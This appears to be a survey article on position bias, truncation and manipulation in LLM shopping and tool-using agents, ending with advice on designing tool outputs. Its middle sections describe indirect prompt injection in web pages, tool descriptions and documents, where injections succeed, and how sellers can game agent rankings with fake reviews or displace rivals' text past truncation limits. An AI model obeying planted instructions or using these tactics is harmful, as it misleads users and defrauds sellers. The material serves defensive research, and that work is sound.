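*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test with a longer list. Agents saw 48 song titles in random order and chose four whose lyrics they wanted to read. Most of the 13 models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose from every position about equally often. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early titles. People in an earlier experiment with 48 songs favoured early positions much more strongly.

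The comparison between agents and people is rough, because the people listened to different songs, by real bands, and could decide how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the capacity to consider all 48 titles. The agents also had assigned ages, countries and favourite genres on which to base their choices, whereas many shopping agents have no such basis.

Ranking a whole list is more sensitive to order than picking from it. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank films for a user, then reversed the input list and asked again. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was 0.67 for lists of 10 films and 0.47 for lists of 30. At 0.47, the two rankings put roughly a quarter of all pairs of films in opposite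 orders.

The model's output is partly random, so runs would disagree somewhat even if the order stayed the same. When one version of the experiment kept the order of 10 films fixed between runs, agreement was 0.90. Reversing the same kind of list lowered agreement to 0.63, so most of the disagreement came from order.

When the model instead picked one film at a time and the program removed each pick from the list, agreement after a reversal rose to 0.69 for 30 films. This method requires one call per item. It improved film recommendations but made book recommendations worse.

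In two other papers from October 2026, the effect of position varies widely in direction and size, though at least some of the models they cover are old. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed 27 sets of choices between two texts, such as product descriptions. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one set, and Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time in another. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among images picked the first one 45% of the time, compared with 28% for random choice. The preference remained when arbitrary codes replaced the letters labelling the images, so the model was not simply favouring the letter A.

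Agents also choose among tools, which they receive as a list. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which a tool's position in that list affected how often agents selected it over equivalent tools.

### Taking the first offer

In all these experiments, the agent saw every option before it chose. In a market where sellers reply at different times, it also has to decide whether to wait for more replies. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message the businesses' agents and pay for one of the offers they receive.

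The researchers tested the effect of search position by reordering three identical businesses in the results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it in 60–100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some settings. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

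This is partly a decision about when to stop, like deciding whether to request another page of results. An agent that pays as soon as it receives an acceptable offer never compares it with later ones. It loses nothing if the businesses are identical, but it pays more than it had to when a slower business would have offered a better price. Buying this way also rewards businesses for answering quickly.

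Another experiment in the same market suggests that customers do lose out, though it does not isolate the cause. The researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100 and measured consumer welfare, the value customers received minus what they paid. Welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suggest that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted. Longer and more confusing conversations could also explain the loss.

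### Why position can decide a choice but not an answer

Recent models show only small position effects when they answer questions from documents, but the order of a product list can still change what they buy. One explanation is that position adds slightly to an option's appeal in both tasks, but this changes the outcome only when the options are otherwise almost equally appealing.

The logit formula shows how this could work. Suppose an agent compares two equally good products, and being first adds 0.62 to a product's score. The agent then chooses the first product 65% of the time, as GPT-4o did when the selling points were weak. The table shows what happens as one product becomes better than the other.

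| Advantage of the better product | Chosen when first | Chosen when second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally good) | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 2 | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.8% | about 1 point |

Choosing between two similar mousepads resembles the first row. Answering a question with one supported answer resembles the last row, because the passage that contains the answer is so much more useful than the others that a small bonus for position rarely changes the result.

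This account is an inference, since none of these studies measured the same model's position bonus in both kinds of task, but several results fit it. In ACES, all three models always found the one product within a stated budget or from a requested brand, even though the products were in the same grid in random order. Telling the agent that the user cared about price reduced the effect of position more than telling it to ignore position did. The large order effect in Xiao and Yu's search experiment also arose when the evidence was nearly tied.

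This explanation may also fit the song experiment, where order hardly mattered even though no title was the right choice. The models had strong preferences of their own, so there may have been few ties for position to break. When agents could not see each other's choices, their recommendations were far more concentrated on a few songs than people's were. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every song is equally popular, the models averaged 0.45 and people 0.19.

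This explanation does not account for GPT-5.2's large gap on Chinese multiple-choice questions, unless the model was often uncertain which option was correct. It also does not explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel so much more than other models that saw the same hotels.

Training may add to the difference. A developer can detect a wrong answer to a question and train the model to avoid it, whatever caused the error. If a model favors the first of two equally good products, it makes no error, so training on correct answers would do little to remove this preference. This explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it.

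Extended reasoning might also help, as it did with questions about documents. ACES excluded reasoning, and none of these experiments tested the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5, so the large effects measured in 2025 may not apply to the agents people now use to shop.

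## How sellers and attackers can exploit order and length

In the shopping experiments, researchers shuffled the products, so nobody was exploiting an agent's preference for the top row. In a real shop, someone decides which product goes there. Other people also write most of what an agent's tools return and decide its order and length, and some of them benefit when the agent misses something.

### Who controls what

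The table lists four parties and the ways in which each could cause an agent to miss or misjudge information.

| Party | What it controls | Possible effect on the agent | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, such as an online shop | The order of results | A good product is *weighted by position* or, on a later page, *not opened* | Buyers and sellers of better products |
| Seller | The text of its own listing | A rival's advantages are *overlooked*, or a long listing leaves later ones *not delivered* | Buyers and rival sellers |
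| Author of a web page | The page's length and layout | An unfavourable detail is *not delivered* or *overlooked* | The agent's user |
| Tool provider | Field order and page size | A late field is *not delivered*, or a later page is *not opened* | The agent's user and the developer who relies on the tool |

Researchers have tested only rewritten listings and instructions planted at different places in pages and files. The tool provider's row is an inference from accidental losses, such as the list of running containers that a harness cut because the tool always put it second. A provider could deliberately choose that order to hide something.

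### Adding text to a product listing

A seller cannot choose its place in the results, but its text can change how a model ranks them. When Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite product titles without inventing features, the products' share of purchases rose by only a few percentage points. Jin, Zeng and colleagues allowed much more freedom in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) and found a far larger effect.

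The researchers took 200 products from each of 15 categories and collected the top ten Amazon search results for each product. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 then ranked the stored listings. The researchers tried to move the tenth-place product up the ranking by adding text to its listing, and changed nothing else. The table gives averages for the most effective type of text.

| Place in the model's ranking | Original listing | With added text |
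|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0% | 91.4% |
| Top three | 0% | 86.6% |
| First | 0% | 80.3% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the zeros to models mostly keeping the listings in the order they received them. But the researchers did not shuffle the listings, and Amazon may have put a product last because it suited the search least, so the zeros don't separate the effect of position from that of relevance. The improvement is better evidence because only the added text changed.

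The most effective texts were written to look like either a buyer's reasoning about the options or a customer review. A third type, a string of characters with no clear meaning, worked less well and was easy to detect by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000, while ordinary listings scored about 30. The imitation reviews scored close to ordinary listings, so a filter for high perplexity would miss them.

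The 80% figure is close to a best case for the seller. The method revised the text in response to how a model ranked the same ten products, whereas a real seller does not know what a customer will search for or which rivals will appear. Only one seller in each list used the method, and if all ten did, only one could come first. The imitation reviews also described purchases that nobody had made, so the result reflects deception as well as persuasive writing.

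### A simulated market

A platform and its sellers can also exploit the same weakness in an agent without ever communicating. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates this with one platform, six sellers and a formula that stands in for the shopping agent. No language model takes part. The formula gives product *i*, with quality $q_i$ and price $p_i$, the score

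$$
U_i=0.15\,q_i-0.30\,p_i+B_i
$$

where $B_i$ adds up the agent's biases. A place in the top three adds 0.90, first place adds another 0.40, and a platform badge adds 1.20. Manipulative wording adds up to 1.50, but less in positions where the agent is likely to overlook it. The scores become probabilities in the same way as in the logit model for ACES.

The platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to sellers' bids. Sellers decide how much to bid and how manipulative to make their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso ran the simulation 100 times. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

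| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Sellers' manipulation helped consumers when the platform ranked by quality. Better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions, so manipulative wording tended to steer the agent toward better products. Once sellers could buy a high position, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both sides learned.

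In another test, the platform ranked by a fixed mix of quality and bids. Sellers' learning helped consumers when bids made up as much as 67% of the ranking, but severely harmed them when bids made up all of it. Affonso describes this as a switch with no middle ground, but the test includes no value between 67% and 100%, so the change could be gradual in that range.

The size of the harm depends on the assumed biases. The best product scores only 0.05 more than the worst on quality and price combined, while first place adds 1.30. Cutting the most expensive product's price to zero would add 0.15 to its score. The position weights are based partly on ACES, but price influenced the agents in ACES much more. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always picked the cheapest of several otherwise identical products.

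The simulated agent gives so little weight to quality and price that its customers depend almost entirely on the ranking. If it chose at random, the surplus would average 0.135, lower than in the exploited market. When Affonso replaced it with an agent that considered only quality and price, the extra harm from both sides learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. The simulation gives a plausible account of how incentives could combine, but its 37% figure is not an estimate of what shoppers lose today.

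### Instructions hidden in tool results

Sellers try to win a comparison, but an attacker may try to give the agent a different task. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a file. The user usually doesn't see them. The attack is possible because a model receives instructions and data as text in the same context window, and can mistake the data for instructions.

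*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 7,216 prompt injections in the bodies of 5,325 web pages. It found another 7,887 in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. An agent whose browsing tool returns only a page's text would not receive the injections in the headers.

The most detailed test of position is in *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents 30 long tasks and planted instructions in 36 places, including emails, web pages and source files. They placed the same wording at the start, middle or end of each item. The percentages below are success rates for runs where the agent had read the injected text, so they leave out attacks that failed because the text never reached the model.

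| Type of task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Work across office applications | GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| General tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |

The end was clearly the most effective position only for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, although Guo and colleagues conclude that it is consistently the most effective. In the coding tasks, the start and end differed by 0.4 points.

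The model mattered far more than position. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions in at most 2.6% of runs for any type of task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19–67%. These low rates apply to one fixed wording. In a separate test on GPT-5.4, three standard wordings never worked, but wording that an attacking model had refined against GPT-4o worked in a third of 30 cases.

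The type of file mattered more than where the instruction appeared in it. GPT-5.4 followed instructions in documentation files 2.6 times as often as the same instructions in code or data files. Developers put real instructions in documentation, which may make fake ones there more believable.

Text in a tool's own description was even more effective. An instruction to copy a file of account data worked every time when placed in a tool description, 17% of the time in a README file and 5% of the time in a data file. A malicious tool provider therefore has an advantage over someone who can only alter what the tool returns.

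### Mixed evidence on position

Later text also had an advantage in other experiments, though not for every model. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed an injection in different fields of a tool result and found that it succeeded more often in later ones. It also worked better when the tool returned free text rather than a structured format such as JSON.

In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) placed a message that falsely claimed authority at the front, middle or end of long documents. Llama 3.1 8B received each document directly, with no tools. The table shows the percentage of documents for which the attack succeeded.

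| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | 53 | 85 | 87 |
| Summarizing emails | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Reviewing a research paper | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Screening a résumé | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Injected instructions were about as dangerous in the middle as at the end, so these results do not follow the U-shaped curve from the 2023 document experiment. An injected instruction is presented as important, unlike a fact that the model has to look for.

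Résumé screening gives different results with other models. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted four kinds of misleading text into résumés and measured the percentage of 150 candidate-job pairs in which the candidate's rating improved.

| Model | Start of the "About" section | End of the résumé |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 35.6 |
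| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21.9 | 19.7 |

Attackers succeeded more often at the end with two of these models and at the start with two others. For GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the attackers' success rate by over 70 percentage points, while position made almost no difference.

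Even models from the same family can differ in where an attack is more likely to work. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to a malicious email at the end of an inbox, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to one at the beginning.

A defender therefore cannot treat any position as safe. Position also affects filters. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that detectors trained on injections in one position did much worse when the injection was elsewhere.

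### Earlier and later tool calls

An attacker may control only one of the sources an agent reads, and the agent may stop before reading it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on the same 20 tasks with an injection at each of five positions, from the result of the first tool call to the result of the fifth.

| Tool call with the injection | Agent stopped before it | Agent reached it but did not follow it | Agent followed it |
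|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the decline came from agents that finished early. Every task needed at most three tool calls, so the agent rarely reached a fourth or fifth call. Stopping early makes agents miss useful records, but here it also kept the agent from reading harmful text. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection, partly because it called fewer tools.

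The evidence is less clear on whether text an agent reads earlier is also more persuasive. Guo and colleagues ran one task 1,440 times with GPT-5.4, using every possible order of four sources. The attack's success rate ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on when the agent read the injection, with no clear trend. Mou and colleagues, however, found that earlier injections worked better.

Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented 12 of the 18 successful attacks. In practice this would be weak protection, because it would not affect an attacker who controls a later source.

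### Long documents and weaker defences

Someone who controls a page's length can also weaken some defences by adding harmless text. In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues kept the attack the same and changed only how much of a research paper surrounded it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
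| None | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| PromptLocate, which tries to find the injected text | 13 | 19 | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections | 0 | 2 | 78 |

A developer who tested MetaSecAlign only on abstracts would have concluded that it stopped every attack. The undefended model was already so vulnerable that extra text could hardly make it more vulnerable.

Longer inputs do not seem to help attackers in general. Across 15 files in the coding tasks, Guo and colleagues found a weak tendency for injections to succeed less often in longer files, which could easily be due to chance. However, *LongPIBench* shows that defences that work on short inputs can fail on long ones.

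### Pushing text past a cut

Long text can also keep other text from reaching the agent at all. Under a prefix cut that keeps *N* characters, a record of length *r* arrives whole only if

$$
a+r\le N
$$

where *a* is the length of everything before it. Whoever writes the earlier text controls *a*, and so has some control over whether later records arrive.

Suppose a tool returns a seller's product description followed by customer reviews, and the harness keeps only the first 6,000 characters. A 1,500-character description leaves room for 4,500 characters of reviews, while a 6,000-character description leaves none. The description can be truthful and contain no instructions, so a prompt injection filter would have nothing to detect. A better model would not help, because the reviews never reach it.

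A head-and-tail cut keeps the start and end of a result, so long text at the start can displace only what is in the middle. Pagination moves the displaced text to a later page, which the agent can still request. Truncation can also work against an attacker. GPT-4o was most likely to follow injections at the end of a tool result, which a cut that keeps only the start would remove.

The clearest documented case of displacement, the missing list of running containers in Sehgal and colleagues' production trace, was an accident. These studies do not show whether anyone has displaced text deliberately. Deliberate displacement could easily go unnoticed, because an ordinary run log contains only the text the agent received, and a long description looks the same whether or not its author meant to hide the text after it.

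## How to design tool outputs so that agents miss less

Where a harness cuts off a tool's output determines which records an agent can miss and how much text a seller needs to push a rival's reviews past the cutoff. Harness developers set the limit and tool authors decide what comes before it, and both can change their designs without changing the model.

### Output limits in current products

OpenAI has changed the output limits in its coding agent, Codex, several times. An early version collected a command's output until it reached 256 lines or 10 KB, whichever came first. A later change, *fix: exec commands that blows up context window*, shows the model the beginning and end of a long output and marks the gap. *Add the utility to truncate by tokens* (Ibrahim, 2025) then made tokens the main unit. Tokens are a better measure than lines of how much the model has to read, since a line limit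 counts a closing bracket and a 5,000-character line of data equally.

The Codex setting `tool_output_token_limit` caps the number of tokens kept in history for each tool output, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. The reference gives no default, but a sample configuration from OpenAI uses 12,000 tokens. Since September 2026, developers have also been able to set a separate limit for each MCP tool, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026), an independent guide. In the guide's example, a code search needs 80,000 tokens to return every match, while a list of 40 chat channels needs fewer than 2,000. The guide recommends a low general limit and higher limits for the few tools that need them, though its suggested numbers are rules of thumb.

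Claude Code lets a tool's author raise the limit on the size of its output. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code shows a warning when an MCP result exceeds 10,000 tokens. Users can change the default maximum of 25,000 tokens, but a tool can declare its own limit of up to 500,000 characters, which overrides the user's setting for text. At four characters per token, a single result could be about 125,000 tokens long and fill an eighth of a million-token window. This is useful for a database schema that the agent needs in full, but a careless or malicious author could flood the conversation.

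Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that work with many tools, limits tool outputs to 100,000 characters and lets the agent search the full text in pages of 10,000 characters. The table compares it with the coding agents.

| Product | Type of result | Limit | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | MCP tool | 25,000 tokens by default | Saved to a file |
| Claude Code | Successful command | About 30,000 characters | Saved to a file |
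| Claude Code | Failed command | About 10,000 characters | Middle lost |
| Codex | Any tool | 12,000 tokens in OpenAI's sample | Removed |
| SWE-agent | Any tool | 100,000 characters by default | Removed |
| Toolathlon | Any tool | 100,000 characters | Searchable in pages |

The same tool can therefore work in one harness and fail in another. The 33,370-character container listing from the production trace would arrive whole in SWE-agent, but under Codex's sample setting it would do so only if its tokens averaged at least 2.8 characters, which is uncertain for JSON full of identifiers. A tool author who doesn't know where the tool will run should assume that only the beginning of its output will arrive.

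### Filtering at the source

Short tool outputs don't need truncation. In *Writing effective tools for agents*, Anthropic recommends replacing a `read_logs` tool, which reads a whole log, with a `search_logs` tool. The agent sends a search term, and the tool searches the whole log and returns the matching lines with some surrounding text.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to choose the filter before it sees the data, and a filter for recently started services would exclude `pay`. The tool can reduce this risk by repeating the filter and giving both counts:

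```
{"filter":"started < 1h","matched":3,"total":6,"services":[ ... ]}
```

The agent can now see that its filter excluded three services.

Anthropic developed much of its advice by repeatedly having Claude Code rewrite its internal tools and testing them on held-out tasks. It found improvements even over tools its researchers had written. But the rewrites changed many things at once, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for filtering.

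Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes agents that write code to call tools and filter the results before they reach the model. The article reports a 98.7% reduction in tokens, from 150,000 to 2,000, but this comes from loading fewer tool descriptions and doesn't measure any change in the length of results.

Codex has a similar feature, with a default limit of 10,000 tokens on the program's final output. The limit does not apply to tool calls inside the program, so the program can search a result much longer than the model could receive. As in the JSON experiments, the risk is that the program runs normally but returns the wrong value.

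### Shorter records

A tool can also fit more records under a limit by leaving out fields. Anthropic suggests an argument called `response_format`, which lets the agent choose between concise and detailed results. In its Slack example, the detailed response takes 206 tokens and the concise one takes 72. At those sizes, a limit of 25,000 tokens would hold 121 detailed responses or 347 concise ones.

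The concise version leaves out the identifiers that the agent needs to fetch replies to a message. An agent that wants to go further must call the tool again for the detailed version. Suppose it reads *n* concise records and then requests *k* of them in detail. This uses fewer tokens than reading everything in detail if

$$
72n+206k<206n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k<0.65\,n
$$

Starting with concise records saves tokens if the agent needs details for fewer than about two thirds of them, not counting the small overhead of the extra calls.

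Anthropic also found that Claude retrieved items more precisely when tools replaced long random identifiers with readable names, or even numbers counting up from zero. This may help agents tell near-duplicates apart, since a model can confuse two 36-character strings more easily than `cart` and `search`.

### Notices that survive the cut

A notice about missing records is useful only if it reaches the model. Many tools put a field such as `has_more` after the data, where a prefix cut removes it along with the last records. The tool should put its counts first:

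```
{"total":60,"returned":30,"next_page":2,"services":[ ... ]}
```

The harness may still cut this result, which would make `returned` wrong because the tool wrote it before the cut. The harness therefore has to count what remains and then add its own notice.

The logs in *TurnCost* suggest that agents narrow their searches more often when a notice includes advice, but the advice has to suit the agent's tools. An agent with a terminal can run `grep` on a saved file, while one that has only `list_services` needs a hint such as `list_services(page=2)`. The harness has the list of the agent's tools, so it can choose between these hints, whereas the tool's author has to guess.

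Anthropic recommends using truncation notices to steer agents towards several small searches instead of one broad one. It also recommends that error messages show a correctly formatted input instead of only an error code. In the MongoDB case, where the agent searched for a field that did not exist, an error naming the unknown field would have been more useful than an empty list.

Joshi notes that a correct empty result can look like a failure and suggests replacing it with a message such as "(completed with no output)". If an agent rereads a file that has not changed, the harness can save tokens by returning "unchanged", but this works only while the earlier copy is still in the context window.

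The notice also has to be true. In a test of Joshi's own harness, a command with a three-second limit kept running after the harness reported a timeout. The command finished its work and held up the agent's turn for 45 seconds. An agent relying on the notice could have started the same job again.

### Passing on a result without reading it

Sometimes the agent needs to move data but not read it. Suppose the engineer asks for a spreadsheet of 12,000 orders, each 40 tokens long. If the model has to copy the orders from one tool to another, it reads 480,000 tokens and writes 480,000 more. It could also change or skip an order while copying.

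A result reference avoids both problems:

1. The order tool stores the complete result and returns an identifier, such as `orders-17`, with the number of rows and the field names.
2. The agent calls the spreadsheet tool with `orders-17` as an argument.
3. The harness gives the spreadsheet tool the stored data.

The model handles perhaps a hundred tokens, and a limit on its input can't remove an order. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes how a software library for managing tools handles results that are too long. The library can store the full result in a private folder and give the model a shortened version, headed by the original size and a result identifier. Developers have to switch this storage on. Otherwise, the header still gives the size, but the agent can't retrieve the full result.

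An agent cannot notice a problem in data it never reads. If a tool saves orders to a spreadsheet and returns only a reference to the file, the agent will report success even if 300 of the orders have a price of zero. A useful reference therefore includes a few computed checks, such as the smallest and largest price and the number of empty fields.

Stored results need protection too. Joshi warns that a saved output can contain passwords that the harness would have hidden from the model. Joshi proposes that every result the model sees must be non-empty and limited in length, while the full output stays retrievable. To test this, a developer runs tools that return nothing, a huge result and a result containing a secret, then checks both the saved file and the text sent to the model. Joshi makes no claims about answer quality, so the reasons to use references are that they save tokens and lower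 the risk of copying errors.

### Removing routine lines from test logs

Most lines in a test log report that something worked. A reduction program can remove them and keep the failures:

```
test_login ... ok
test_cart ... ok
test_pay ... FAIL
  expected 200, got 503
test_stock ... ok
```

becomes

```
[3 passing tests omitted; full log: /tmp/test.log]
test_pay ... FAIL
  expected 200, got 503
```

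The program first groups the lines by test to keep a failing test's output whole. It then replaces the passing tests with a count and saves the complete log. If it does not recognise the log's format, it should leave the text unchanged, because parsing it wrongly could remove the error.

In Oin's comparison, selecting the failure lines helped much less once the agent could search the full log, so a log reducer mainly saves an agent work.

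A test that passed can also cause a later failure. For example, `test_cart` might leave the database locked, which makes `test_pay` fail. The reduced log no longer shows that `test_cart` ran just before the failure. Keeping the names of the preceding tests, along with any warnings, would preserve this information and add only a few tokens.

### Summaries suited to each tool

Harnesses also shorten results that the agent has already read, to make room for new ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes this as progressively reducing older observations. What a summary keeps can depend on the tool. For a file, it might give the path and number of lines; for a search, the query and number of matches; and for a command, the exit status, which shows whether it succeeded.

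One of Joshi's examples replaces a tool's output with "ran X, exit 0, 40 lines". The agent can see that the command succeeded, so it has less reason to repeat it, but it can no longer see a warning that was on, say, line 12. Joshi lists this as one of two options, the other being to blank all but the last few results, and does not count it as tested.

The summary can include a path to the full result, but Fan and colleagues found that agents may not use it. Joshi also warns against clearing results that record decisions, such as a user's answer to a question. The harness should keep these results in full because rerunning a command will not recover them.

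### Shuffling lists and combining the answers

These designs determine what the model receives, but the model may still favour an item because of its place in a list. To counter this, a program can show the model the same list in several orders and combine its choices.

In a full rotation, every item appears once in every position, which takes eight calls for eight products. Under the logit formula from the shopping experiments, each item's position bonuses then add up to the same total, so position gives no item an overall advantage.

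Making two calls, one with the list and one with its reverse, removes only part of the effect of position. When Claude Sonnet 4 read eight identical products as JSON, the first had an estimated 30.2% chance of being chosen and the last 4.1%. Averaged over both orders, the products at the two ends each have a 17.2% chance and the two in the middle 10.4%. A product in the best position is still 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one in the worst, down from more than seven times with a single order.

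Fairer choices are not necessarily more accurate. In the earlier example, the better of two products leads by 2 on the logit scale, and being first adds 0.62. The table shows the possible outcomes if the model chooses once in each order and the two choices are independent.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Better product both times | 75% |
| Different products | 24% |
| Worse product both times | 1% |

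If the program settles disagreements by tossing a coin, it ends up with the worse product about 13% of the time, the same as if it had asked once in a random order. The extra call helps only if the program uses the disagreement, for example by choosing the cheaper product or asking the user.

Shuffling the listings once is therefore the easiest way to protect against sellers who pay for the top position. In this example, it leaves the average error rate unchanged, but no seller can count on the advantage of being listed first.

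Attempts to correct for order have also had limited success in practice. Cuconasu and colleagues found that rearranging passages worked no better than shuffling them, and Bito and colleagues' one-at-a-time method helped with films but not with books. Shuffling can also destroy information, because a search engine's ranking is some evidence of relevance and the lines of a log make sense only in the order they were written.

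### An audit of one tool

A developer needs to know which failure the tool causes before choosing a fix. Suppose the online shop has grown to 60 services and each record is 200 characters long. The `list_services` tool returns 20 services under `started` and then 40 under `running`, for a total of about 12,000 characters. The harness keeps only the first 6,000 characters. The overloaded service, `pay`, is 25th in the `running` list, and the engineer again asks why payments are slow.

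The developer can run the following tests, 20 times each:

1. **Log both versions.** Save the produced and the delivered text, then compare them record by record. In Codex, a hook called `on_mcp_tool_result` receives each MCP result before the limit applies, as *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* explains, so it can save the produced version. The shop's tool produces 60 records and the harness delivers 30, of which only ten are from `running`.
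2. **Reverse the key order.** With `running` first, `pay` is the 25th record overall and survives the cut.
3. **Remove the limit.** Restore the original order and deliver everything. This separates the effect of delivering `pay` from the effect of moving it.
4. **Move the target item.** Still without a limit, put `pay` first in the whole listing and then last, and shuffle the other records in each run.
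5. **Deliver a file.** Save the result, give the agent a short preview without `pay`, and check the tool calls to see which file it opened and how far it read.

The table shows invented results. "Delivered" counts the runs in which the record for `pay` reached the model through this tool.

| Version | Delivered | Correct answers | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, with limit | 0 | 9 | 7 |
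| `running` first, with limit | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Original order, no limit | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| `pay` first, no limit | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| `pay` last, no limit | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Saved file with preview | 12 | 13 | 5 |

Truncation by the harness explains most of the errors in this example. When the agent receives `pay`, it usually answers correctly wherever the record is. The agent found the nine correct answers in the first row by using other tools, which explains the extra calls. Anthropic treats many redundant calls as a sign that a tool's page size or token limit needs adjusting, so the developer should record calls and tokens as well as accuracy.

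In the file version, the agent never received the record in eight runs. Naming the file and saying why it matters might help, as it did with the PHREEQC reports.

Twenty runs are enough to detect the effect of the cut but not a small position effect. The difference between 9 and 18 correct answers is more than three times its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, but a difference between 17 and 18 could easily be due to chance. At an accuracy of about 85%, the developer would need roughly 400 runs of each version before a difference of five percentage points was twice its standard error.

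The audit should also test more than one fault. If `pay` is the busiest service in every test, the agent may learn its name from another tool, and the truncation will look harmless. The developer should include a fault that only `list_services` can reveal and some cases in which nothing is wrong. Running the same version several times shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

Position may still affect choices between similar items. To test this, the developer gives `cart` and `search` the same high reading, asks the agent which one to investigate first, and swaps their places between runs, counting choices by position rather than by service. If the agent picks the first-listed service in 16 of 20 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if position had no effect.

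If outsiders write any of the records, a test with a very long description is also worthwhile. Adding 3,000 characters to the first description would push 15 later records past the truncation point. Limiting the length of each field would prevent this, whether the long description was an accident or an attack.

In the shop example, a row-aware cut that kept the first 15 records of each list would still drop `pay`, which is 25th. Sorting each list by processor use before the cut would put `pay` first in `running`. A question about memory would need a different order, so the tool should also have a `sort_by` argument and include the sort order in its result.
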